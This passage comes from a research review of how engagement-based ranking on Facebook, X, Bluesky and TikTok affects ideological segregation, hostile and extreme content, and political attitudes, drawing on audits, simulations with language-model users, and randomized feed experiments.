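The estimates are stable, which is somewhat reassuring. But the last row, which excludes the 2016 presidential election, includes only one survey from before the overhaul, so it cannot show whether the groups were already diverging.

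Part of the difference may also come from the comparison group. In the simplest analysis of the July 2016 to July 2018 surveys, the estimated effect is 8.9 points, because non-moderate views rose by 5.7 points among Facebook users and fell by 3.2 points among users of other platforms. The fall could be due to chance, but it accounts for more than a third of the estimate, and a change in Facebook's ranking would not obviously make people who don't use Facebook more moderate.

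The size of the main estimate is another reason for caution. On a base of 19%, an effect of 7.2 points would mean that the overhaul made very liberal or very conservative views more than a third more common among Facebook users than they would otherwise have been. But the gap in news clicks that Fraxanet and colleagues measured widened moderately after the overhaul and then began to narrow. Posts by friends or politicians, which the data on news links miss, could have changed how people described their politics, but an effect near the lower end of the interval fits the click data better.

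## How much segregation comes from ranking and how much from users

Differences between the news that liberals and conservatives click on can arise at three stages. People first choose friends, pages and groups, which may share mostly one side's news. The ranking then places some of those posts near the top. Finally, users decide which links to open. The engagement weight directly affects only the ranking, so its importance depends on how much of the difference arises at that stage.

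### Inventory, feed and clicks

Researchers compare users' inventories, feeds and clicks to separate the effect of ranking from that of users' own behavior. The inventory is everything a user's friends, pages and groups have shared, and the feed is what appeared on the user's screen. If the feeds of left-leaning and right-leaning users differ more than their inventories do, ranking probably contributed to the difference. Scrolling also plays a part, because users see links far down the feed only if they scroll to them.

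A common measure is an index based on 2011 work by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. It starts from the share of each outlet's audience that is conservative:

segregation index = average conservative share at the outlets conservatives visit − average conservative share at the outlets liberals visit

The index is 0 if all visits go to the same outlet and 1 if the two sides have no outlet in common (Messing, 2023, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*).

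Suppose equal numbers of liberals and conservatives see links to two outlets, one at −1 on the political scale and one at +1. For each group, the outlet on its side supplies 60% of the links in the inventory, 70% of those in the feed and 80% of those clicked. In the feed, the average conservative share of an outlet's audience is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for the links conservatives see and 0.42 for the links liberals see. The index is the difference, 0.16.

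| | Links from own side | Segregation index | Gap in average slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 60% | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Feed | 70% | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Clicks | 80% | 0.36 | 1.2 |

The ranking and users' clicks each shifted 10 in every 100 links to the user's own side, and each added 0.4 to the gap in slant. But the ranking raised the index by 0.12 and users' clicks raised it by 0.20, because the index grows faster when the audiences are already far apart. The index therefore makes users' choices look much more important than the ranking, although the two shifts were the same size.

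The index also doesn't account for how far apart the outlets are politically. Braghieri and colleagues give the example of liberals and conservatives who live in different places and read only neutral local news. Segregation between the two groups is at its maximum, even though the news they read does not differ in slant.

### Friends, ranking and choice in 2014

Bakshy and colleagues made the first large comparison of this kind, using 10.1 million US Facebook users who stated their ideology on their profiles. Over six months, friends' shares gave these users about 3.8 billion chances to see a link to hard news. Links appeared on screen in 903 million of those cases, about a quarter, and users clicked 59 million times.

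The researchers counted a link as cross-cutting if it was popular mainly with people on the other political side. The figures below come from their summary for Facebook, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (2015). The journal article puts the share of cross-cutting links among those posted by friends one percentage point higher for each side.

| Cross-cutting share of hard news | Liberals | Conservatives |
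|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked | 20% | 29% |

The largest drop in exposure to opposing political views, on both sides, comes from having like-minded friends. The feed left out three quarters of what friends shared but hardly changed its political mix.

The researchers also measured how much less likely each side was to see and click on cross-cutting links than links from its own side. The ranking made liberals 8% less likely to see cross-cutting links and conservatives 5% less likely. Users' own choices made liberals 6% less likely to click on them and conservatives 17% less likely. The article's conclusion that choices mattered more than the algorithm therefore holds for conservatives but not for liberals.

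This comparison may also understate the effect of the ranking. People click less on links further down the feed, but neither estimate includes this effect. The researchers removed it from the estimate for users' choices by adjusting the click figures for position, and the estimate for the ranking covers only whether a link appeared.

In the Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015), the communication scholar Christian Sandvig objected to how Facebook's researchers framed their results. He read the same numbers as showing that users select like-minded news and that the algorithm modestly accelerates this. The two effects are not independent, because Facebook's ranking took account of which sites a user had clicked on before. A user's earlier choices could therefore show up later as an effect of the ranking.

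The sample probably overstates segregation among Facebook users in general. In *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), the same researchers reported that people who state their ideology use Facebook more often. Within the sample, people with weaker affiliations had more cross-cutting news at every stage, so people who state no ideology might have even more.

### Every adult user in 2020

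González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, using aggregated data for 208 million US users during the 2020 election. They included news that publishers, politicians and other organisations posted on their Pages and news that members posted in Groups. Segregation was high in the news users could have seen, higher in the news that appeared in their feeds and highest in the news they engaged with. These results give ranking a larger role than Bakshy and colleagues had suggested.

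A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, with no equivalent on the left. That part included most of the stories that Facebook's fact-checking partners had rated as misinformation. In Northeastern Global News' *Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*, David Lazer, who co-led the study, attributed much of the segregation to Pages and Groups rather than to what users share with one another. The 2014 data covered only friends' shares, so they would have missed segregation from Pages and Groups.

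Messing, who co-wrote the 2015 article, disputes the finding about the ranking, citing the new study's own results. Segregation rises between inventory and feed when the researchers score whole websites, but not when they score individual links. This can happen with sites such as YouTube. Suppose the inventory offers liberals a left-wing YouTube video and conservatives a right-wing one. Segregation by website is 0, because both groups are offered YouTube. If the ranking replaces the videos with articles from a left-wing and a right-wing news site, segregation by website rises to 1, while segregation by individual link is 1 both before and after.

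Messing's reading is more convincing as a description of the average user, because people see particular stories, not whole websites. Although the average effect was zero, segregation was slightly higher after ranking for links that friends and Pages shared, in line with the 2015 result, and lower for links from Groups.

The ranking also seems to have shifted both sides' feeds toward liberal news, compared with their inventories. Liberals therefore saw more like-minded news, while conservatives saw more from the other side. Such a shift can leave the gap between the two groups unchanged. Messing suspects that Facebook was removing or demoting conservative posts more often than liberal ones because they more often broke or nearly broke its rules. If so, part of the ranking's measured effect was unrelated to engagement.

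The inventory reflects Facebook's recommendations of friends, Pages and Groups as well as users' choices, and Messing accepts that the 2015 article neglected this. If someone joins a partisan group because Facebook suggested it, the group's posts enter the inventory, and these studies include those posts in the baseline for measuring the algorithm's effect.

### What "83% from the feed" includes

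From their scores for individual articles, Braghieri and colleagues calculate a polarization index, which measures ideological segregation:

polarization index = (average slant for Republicans − average slant for Democrats) / 5

They divide by five because their working scale runs from −2.5 to +2.5. For clicks on Facebook in 2019, the index was 0.16, equivalent to 89% of the distance between the average New York Times article and the average Fox News article. When they gave every article its outlet's average score, the index fell to 0.10, because Democrats and Republicans often read different articles from the same outlet.

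The index was 0.13 for the articles that appeared in users' feeds, which is 83% of the index for the articles they clicked on (calculated before rounding). If users had clicked at random on what they saw, the index for clicks would have been only 17% lower.

The 83% covers everything that determines what appears on the screen, including friends, Pages and Groups as well as the ranking. To estimate the part that friends play, Braghieri and colleagues imagined a feed containing only what friends shared. They combined the friendship patterns from the 2015 article with what liberals, moderates and conservatives shared in 2019. Such a feed would produce at least 60% of the actual gap in exposure.

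Friends' sharing could account for at least about half of the gap in clicks (60% of 83%) and users' choice of links for about a sixth, which leaves at most about a third for Pages, Groups and the ranking combined. These proportions are rough, because the 60% figure uses a different definition of partisanship from the headline index and the friendship data were five years old. The figure also treats what friends share as independent of the ranking, although people often share things that the ranking has shown them.

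In browsing records from late 2019, the gap in slant between the news Republicans and Democrats read was 0.52 points when they reached an outlet through social media and 0.50 when they went straight to its homepage. People can evidently sort themselves almost as thoroughly without a social media feed, although those who go straight to a homepage may differ from those who arrive through social media.

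But on homepages, the gap came almost entirely from readers' choice of outlet. Among readers of the same outlet, it was only 0.01 points for homepage visits, compared with 0.12 for visits through social media. The 0.12 figure is uncertain, since it is significant only at the 10% level, but it fits the idea that friends and feeds send left- and right-leaning readers to different articles from the same newspaper.

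*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) provides firmer evidence that the inventory matters. The experiment offered Facebook users subscriptions to either liberal or conservative outlets, chosen at random. The offers substantially changed the slant of the news sites people visited, so people don't simply seek out the same news whatever their feed contains. According to *Social Media and Polarization Slides* (2024), a presentation of the experiment, Facebook's algorithm also limited how many posts users saw from outlets they disagreed with, so ranking can hide some of the other side's news even from people who subscribe to it.

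### A platform of simulated users

Perhaps the strongest challenge to blaming ranking for segregation comes from a simulation in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025). A language model played 500 users of a small platform, each with a profile based on a respondent to the American National Election Studies. Over 10,000 steps, randomly chosen users could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

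The simulated users quickly sorted themselves by party. On average over five runs, about 92% of follows stayed within a party. This corresponds to a score of −0.84, which is the share of follows that crossed party lines minus the share that stayed within them. A tenth of the posts received 90% of the reposts. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of about 0.1.

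Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement ranking. Their basic platform doesn't quite show this, because it included a form of engagement ranking. Half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the user followed, and the software filled the other half with popular posts from other accounts, chosen based on their reposts.

A better test is the version in which the newest posts replaced the popular ones. The table gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 if one user or post has everything:

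| | Popular posts | Newest posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient, followers | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| Gini coefficient, reposts | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Followers of the most-followed user | 203 | 56 |
| Reposts of the most-reposted post | 243 | 57 |

Removing engagement ranking did not reduce sorting by party, so segregation in this simulation did not depend on that ranking. The change did remove much of the inequality, because popular posts no longer gained extra visibility from being popular. Another version favoured posts with few reposts, which resembles giving engagement a negative weight. That also reduced inequality but had no measurable effect on party sorting.

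Switching to the newest posts strengthened the link between partisanship and influence, whereas under Germano and colleagues' model, extreme posts should become less prominent. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the rest of the feed is neutral. The stronger link may also reflect a smaller role for luck. When popularity attracts more followers, an early lead can give a moderate user hundreds of them, which obscures any general preference for partisans. If early leads didn't grow this way, the same preference would produce a higher correlation.

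The simulation measures whom users follow, not the political slant of what they see or click on. Half of each timeline always came from followed accounts, so changing the other half may have been unlikely to undo the sorting. The simulated users also could not comment or click, so the simulation cannot test how many points a comment should earn relative to a click.

Simulated users can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but they are much less reliable for estimating the size of the effect. A language model playing a Republican or Democrat may be more consistently partisan than most real Republicans and Democrats. Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns with two other language models, but those models could share the same bias.

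Comparing simulations with experiments on people would help show whether simulated users behave like real ones. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) made such a comparison with 13,835 simulated users who saw real posts from X. Adding verified news to their feeds increased engagement with news, as it did in a study of people, and the effect was similar relative to the amount of news added. Moving news higher up the feed had an even larger effect, but this result was not compared with people. The comparison also did not test whether simulated users choose political friends as people do.

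### Different years, different partisans

These studies disagree partly because they define partisans differently. Braghieri and colleagues' index is 0.16 for registered Democrats and Republicans but 0.27 when they use Facebook's own labels, which probably pick out stronger partisans. The 2015 article covered only people who declared an ideology, while for 2020 Facebook's software estimated users' leanings. In Nyhan, Settle and colleagues' *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), which also used Facebook data from the 2020 election, the software scored users from 0 (left) to 1 (right) and counted everyone above 0.5 as conservative and everyone else as liberal. A cutoff like this includes people who lean only slightly, and they may read much the same news whichever side they fall on.

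Facebook also changed between the studies. The 2014 data predate Meaningful Social Interactions, while the 2019 data were collected when comments and reshares carried high weights. Fraxanet and colleagues note that Facebook made emergency "break-glass" changes to the feed around the 2020 election and did not fully disclose them. A difference between 2014 and 2020 could therefore reflect the new weights, the emergency measures, the growth of partisan Groups or a change in the users themselves.

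None of these studies isolates the effect of the engagement weight. Comparing the inventory with the feed measures the combined effect of everything the ranking does, including personalisation, predictions of clicks and penalties for false news. Even if segregation clearly increased from inventory to feed, a platform could not infer what would happen if it cut the weight of a comment from 30 points to 15. The chronological-feed experiment of 2020 has the same limitation, since it removed the whole ranking at once.

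A higher weight could also increase segregation in ways that these comparisons attribute to users. If it moves a partisan post up the feed, more people see and reshare the post, and each reshare adds it to their friends' inventories. Those inventories would then already reflect some of the ranking's effect.

A study by Shaw suggests that this concern is realistic. Shaw used Facebook data from 2017 to 2019 to estimate how strongly one political group's sharing predicted what other groups saw. By this measure, like-minded sorting in the network rose by 117% at the time of an algorithm update. Friendships are unlikely to have changed that much at once, so the update probably changed whose shares reached whom. The apparent influence of friends can therefore depend partly on the ranking. But an update may combine several changes, so a higher engagement weight alone may not explain the increase.

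## Whether engagement ranking shows more hostile and extreme posts than other feeds

A ranking can make feeds angrier or more extreme for both liberals and conservatives, so comparing the two groups' feeds isn't enough to measure its effects. Researchers also use audits, which compare the posts a ranking shows a user with those the same user, or a similar one, gets from another feed. X is convenient to audit because users can switch between its ranked For You feed and its Following feed, which favours recent posts from the accounts they follow.

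Audits measure different properties of posts. A hostile post attacks a person or group, and a partisan post favours one political side. Neither has to be extreme. For example, a moderate politician's insult to a moderate rival is hostile but close to the centre.

### Why the baseline matters

The For You feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so it can show a different share of hostile posts than the chronological feed even if its ranking does not favor them. Suppose 10% of posts from followed accounts are hostile, compared with 20% of posts from the rest of the platform. If a feed takes half its posts at random from each source, 15% of them will be hostile, which is 1.5 times the share in the chronological feed. That ratio is useful to someone choosing between the two feeds. Someone deciding how many points a comment should earn can instead compare the feed with a random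 draw from the same two sources, which gives a ratio of 1 in this example.

A chronological feed is also a biased sample, since it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Like the inventories in the Facebook studies, it also reflects past ranking, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. If ranking makes posts across the platform more hostile, both feeds become more hostile, and an audit that compares them would not detect the shared increase.

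### Anger and hostility on Twitter and X

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, and the researchers obtained the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Both feeds came from the same person at the same time, so differences between people could not explain differences between the feeds.

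Participants then rated the roughly twenty tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see others like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged its ideological leaning, whether the author expressed hostility towards the other side, and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, between the ranked and the chronological tweets. By a common rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

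| Outcome | Effect of ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship (distance from the centre) | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

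All these differences are statistically significant. The largest is in the anger of political tweets, while the increases in hostility and partisanship are fairly small. Participants' own politics could have biased their ratings, but the language model GPT-4 gave the same tweets similar ratings. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a 2020 national survey. However, the political effects held for left-leaning and right-leaning participants separately, except that left-leaning participants did not feel significantly better about their own side.

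The changes in how readers viewed each side are reactions to single tweets and may not last. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested longer-term effects on opinion in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same feeds in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* to see which accounts gained readers. They used a language model to identify agitating tweets, meaning those that stirred up controversy or conflict. Accounts with a larger share of agitating tweets tended to gain readers in the ranked feed. Among equally agitating accounts, those that posted more about politics lost readers, so the ranking seems to have favoured conflict rather than politics in general.

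News organisations such as the Associated Press, the New York Times and the BBC were among the accounts that lost the most readers. Their calmer tone may explain only part of the loss, because accounts that posted many links to other sites also lost readers.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar increase in hostility on X nearly two years later. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on US presidential election day. The language model GPT-4o operated each account as one of 14 invented personas, each with a fixed age, background and political outlook. Every day, each account spent four sessions on each feed, where it could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

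| Kind of post | Share of Following feed | Share of For You feed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | +39% |
| Polarizing | 14.0% | 18.5% | +32% |
| Political | 38.0% | 43.4% | +14% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | +23% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | −6% (not significant) |

"Toxic" here means that a post contains abusive or harmful language, and "polarizing" means that it sets social groups against each other in moral terms. Both categories describe how hostile a post is, not how extreme it is. The relative increase is larger for toxic posts, but the absolute increase is smaller, at about 1.5 extra posts per hundred compared with 4.5 for polarizing posts.

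The increase in toxic posts occurred only among left-leaning accounts, which saw 80% more of them in the For You feed. Right-leaning accounts saw no significant change. The accounts could not reply to posts, so their own angry replies cannot explain the difference, but opening the replies under a post they disliked may have sent X a similar signal.

As Morosini and colleagues acknowledge, their comparison includes the effect of adding posts from outside the accounts a user follows, so it does not isolate the effect of the scoring. The test accounts were also new and followed accounts chosen from X's suggestions, so X helped shape the baseline. GPT-4o's reactions may also differ from those of real users. Even so, the two audits' findings on hostility agree, although their methods and the periods they covered were different.

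### What users said they wanted

Participants in the 2023 audit wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. What users did therefore conflicted with what they said they wanted mainly over politics.

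Milli and colleagues used the ratings to build another feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets. A tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random.

This feed showed less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking did. But hostility fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Partisanship fell mainly because the feed showed fewer tweets from the other side.

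A feed can become less hostile and more one-sided at once. Suppose it has four political tweets from the reader's side and four from the other, and two tweets from each side attack the opposing side. If the reader rejects the two attacks on their own side, the number of hostile tweets falls from four to two, but the reader's side now supplies four of six tweets instead of four of eight. In the audit, readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's ranking.

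Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility. This greatly reduced hostility and avoided the increase in like-minded tweets. Both versions drew from only about twenty tweets, roughly half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected. A platform could choose from thousands of posts, including civil posts by political opponents that may have been rare in the sample.

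In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people set the values they wanted their feed to favour, and the resulting order of posts did not correlate with that of the engagement feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults also distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. They considered the balance of perspectives across the whole feed instead of judging each post alone. Users can't express a wish for balance by rating single posts, so a feed built from such ratings may be more one-sided than they would like.

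### Replies and the gap between Democrats and Republicans

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examined which kinds of engagement might lead a ranking away from what users value. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 US users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party, and collected both feeds through a browser extension. They then studied which posts from followed accounts the ranking was more likely to promote into For You. This comparison excluded posts from accounts users didn't follow, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of scoring than the audit with AI-run accounts does.

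The study measured personal values, not hostility or extremity. Participants stated how important 19 basic values were to them, and a language model trained on human judgements identified the same values in posts. The ranking favoured posts that expressed conformity, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others and protecting nature.

The researchers then calculated how well different sets of posts matched each person's values. A correlation of 1 means that the values appear in the person's own order of importance, and −1 means the reverse order:

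| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

For the full set of posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, with no difference between the parties. So people followed accounts that suited their values, and liked and reposted posts that did too, but their replies did not show the same preference. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X's 2023 formula weighted them far more heavily than likes.

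Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that conflict with their values, the ranking counts the replies as interest and shows them more such posts, and they reply again. Republicans may be less affected because the posts they encounter and reply to fit their values better. The most popular posts on the platform also matched Republicans' values more closely.

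The evidence for this explanation is thin. The analysis of personal engagement used 961 acts by 149 people, and only about 65 of those acts (6.8%) were replies. The party gap could also arise without any feedback loop. The study appears to compare everyone's values with a single set of values that the ranking favoured across all users. If Republicans care more about tradition and security, a ranking that promotes such posts for everyone will suit them better, whatever anyone replies to. A replication found a similar gap (−0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans), but this does not show which explanation is right. Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test with more data.

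Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support to the study's explanation after it came out. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces a post in which he said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to users seeing "ragebait", and that X knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. He said that X had boosted predicted replies to friends' posts a month earlier, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The post gave no data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but people from platforms rarely blame a particular active signal so directly.

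### Which political side gains

Twitter's own audit is older but much larger. When the company introduced personalised ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of users with the ranked feed. The study measured reach, the number of people who saw at least one tweet from a party's politicians between April and August 2020. An amplification of 0% means equal reach in both groups, and 100% means ranking doubled it.

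Ranking increased the reach of every major party in the seven countries studied. In six of them, the main party of the right gained more than the main party of the left. In Canada, the right gained 167% and the left 43%; in Britain, the gains were 176% and 112%. In Germany, the difference was not significant.

Individual right-wing politicians, however, did not gain significantly more than left-wing ones. Party and individual gains can differ because politicians in the same party can reach the same people. Suppose ranking doubles the reach of two politicians in a party from 100 users each to 200. If both reached the same 100 users before and each gains a different 100, the party's reach triples from 100 to 300. If their audiences never overlap, it doubles from 200 to 400.

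More recent audits also found an advantage for the right. In an audit by Morosini and colleagues in November 2024, ranking amplified right-leaning posts by 22% for left-leaning accounts and by 25% for right-leaning accounts, which also saw 17% fewer left-leaning posts. Ranking therefore showed left-leaning users more posts from the other side, many of which may have been hostile. Efstratiou and colleagues found that in 2023, Democrats and Republicans saw more of the same accounts in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. Ranking can thus show users more hostile posts while reducing ideological segregation in what they see.

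Their analysis also suggests why right-leaning accounts gained readers. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's tweets were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Elon Musk had replied to or retweeted 17% of the right-leaning accounts but only 4% of the left-leaning ones, and the accounts he engaged with reached more people through the ranked feed. After adjusting for these and other traits, Efstratiou and colleagues found no remaining advantage for right-leaning accounts, although left-leaning accounts still lost readers. These are correlations, so they don't prove that agitation or Musk's attention caused the gains.

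An account's history can affect its reach even when the content is the same. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (Wang and Singhal, 2026) compared posts with identical text and similar age on Bluesky, where users can choose among feeds run by independent operators. In a third of the matched sets, one copy appeared in a feed's top 50 while another did not. Authors whose posts the feed had shown before tended to do better. If hostile posts come disproportionately from such authors, an audit may mistake some of the effect of account history for an effect of hostility.

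Ibrahim, Jang and Aldahoul (2025) ran 323 experiments on TikTok with test accounts that first watched videos favouring one party or the other (*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*). The Republican skew in the recommendations came mainly from videos attacking the opposing party. The skew remained when the researchers accounted for likes, comments, shares and views, so differences in popularity alone do not explain it.

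### Posts from the far ends

The evidence that ranking amplifies extreme posts is weaker than the evidence that it amplifies hostile ones. Huszár and colleagues found that far-left and far-right parties in countries such as Spain, France and Germany generally gained less reach from Twitter's ranking than moderate parties in the same country. This is evidence against ranking generally favoring extremes, but the study covers only elected politicians and measures how many people their posts reached, not how much of the feed they made up. A party with devoted followers may already reach most of its potential audience without ranking, so ranking would add less.

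Huszár and colleagues found that ranking increased the reach of partisan US news sources more than that of centrist ones when they used ratings from AllSides, an organisation that rates media bias. With ratings from another organisation, Ad Fontes, neutral sources still gained less than most others, but partisan left-wing sources also gained relatively little. They caution that a news source can consistently favour one party without promoting an extreme ideology.

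The 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues comes closer to measuring extremity. Its partisanship score is a tweet's distance from the centre, from 0 to 2, as judged by readers. But an increase in the average does not have to come from the far ends:

| Distance from the centre | Baseline | More one-sided tweets | More extreme tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 tweets | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 tweets | 6 | 2 |
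| 2 | 2 tweets | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The audit found that ranked political tweets were, on average, slightly further from the centre. This does not show that far-left or far-right tweets became more common, because replacing neutral tweets with moderately partisan ones can raise the average as much as replacing moderately partisan tweets with extreme ones.

Extreme users may see more extreme posts because of personalisation. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) compared how much Twitter's ranking amplified accounts that participants already followed. Among 51 far-left participants, it amplified tweets from far-left accounts by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5% to 42.6%). Among 92 participants on the left or centre-left, tweets from accounts further to the left seemed to lose visibility, though the interval included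 zero. This looks more like ranking that favours views similar to the user's than ranking that favours extreme views in general, so it corresponds to a higher λ rather than a higher η in the model of Germano and colleagues.

YouTube's role is also disputed. According to *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of research on radicalisation, early work found that recommendations led viewers of milder right-wing channels towards more extreme ones, but some evidence suggests that YouTube began to favour mainstream media after changing its algorithm around 2019.

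The most direct recent evidence of extreme parties gaining visibility comes from Germany. Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025), in *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, set up two almost identical test accounts on X, which followed seven to nine politicians from each of eight parties. They saved the For You feed every half hour for four weeks in January 2025 and compared each party's share of politicians' posts in the feed with its share of all posts by 436 politicians. The right-hand column adds another possible baseline, calculated from the number of politicians the test accounts followed:

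| Party | Share in For You feed | Share of all politicians' posts | Share of followed politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSW (far left) | 10.6% | 1.4% | 10.9% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 1% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Greens | 5.2% | 23.3% | 12.5% |
| CDU (centre-right) | 9.9% | 13.5% | 14.1% |
| AfD (far right) | 37.9% | 15.2% | 12.5% |

The AfD is heavily over-represented relative to both its share of all posts and the number of its politicians the test accounts followed. The BSW is over-represented more than sevenfold relative to its share of all posts, but its share is almost exactly what one would expect from the number of its politicians the accounts followed. The accounts followed seven of the 13 BSW accounts in the study and only eight of the 89 Green ones, which gave the BSW an advantage relative to its small number of posts.

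Prama and colleagues also adjusted for likes, replies, views and whether the test accounts followed the author. Posts by the BSW and the AfD still appeared more often than expected, by 3.97 and 1.09 appearances per post respectively. But posts by the CSU, the CDU's mainstream Bavarian sister party, exceeded the expected number by 1.30, more than the AfD's did. The adjusted model explained only 7% of the variation in how often posts appeared.

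The AfD's posts also drew more likes and retweets on average than those of other parties, and engagement ranking promotes posts that get more of both. But Musk, X's owner, began publicly supporting the party on 20 December 2024, and engagement with its posts was about twice as high in January as between mid-November and mid-December. The AfD's prominence may therefore be due as much to Musk's endorsement as to the party's position on the political scale.

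## Whether a different ranking changes political attitudes

Seeing more hostile or one-sided posts does not necessarily change what people believe. Researchers have tested this by giving randomly chosen users a different feed and later surveying everyone in the study about politics. Random assignment avoids the main weakness of the survey estimates around Facebook's 2018 overhaul, which compare groups that may already have been diverging. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Two experiments on X found changes, one in policy views and the other in feelings about the opposing party.

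### Three months of altered Facebook feeds

For the 2020 US presidential election, outside academics ran a series of experiments with researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not suppress results, according to the team's own summary, the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Michael Wagner, a professor who assessed the collaboration, thought Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the academics' independence but considered the studies rigorous.

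Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led two of the experiments, each lasting three months. In one, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for randomly chosen participants from a group of about 23,000 Facebook users and a separate group of Instagram users. In the other, they removed all reshared posts from some participants' Facebook feeds. Participants in the reshare experiment came from the 193,880 people who had agreed to take part, only 1.3% of those who saw the invitation.

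The third experiment, in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, had 23,377 participants. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook moved posts from friends, Pages and groups on a participant's own political side lower in the treatment group's feeds. The average participant in that group saw 92 such posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group.

The three treatments changed the political mix of the feed by very different amounts:

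| Facebook feed | Posts from own side | Posts from other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 2.6 |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 2.6 |
| Own side moved down | 36.2% | 27.9% | 1.3 |

Most of the remaining posts came from sources without a clear leaning. The chronological feed and the feed without reshares were slightly more neutral than usual, but the balance between the two sides stayed the same. Only the experiment on like-minded sources changed that balance substantially.

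Judging by figures from the Center for Social Media and Politics, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook from about 32 to 18 per thousand but increased posts from untrustworthy sources from about 26 to 44. Political posts became 15% more common. On Instagram, uncivil posts did not fall. If incivility and misinformation both affect attitudes, the effects of seeing less of one and more of the other could partly cancel out in an experiment like this.

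In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), removing reshares from participants' Facebook feeds cut the political news they saw by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Participants also clicked and reacted less, and they knew less about the news. The loss of knowledge may not apply to Facebook users in general, because it was no longer clear after the researchers weighted the results to represent all users.

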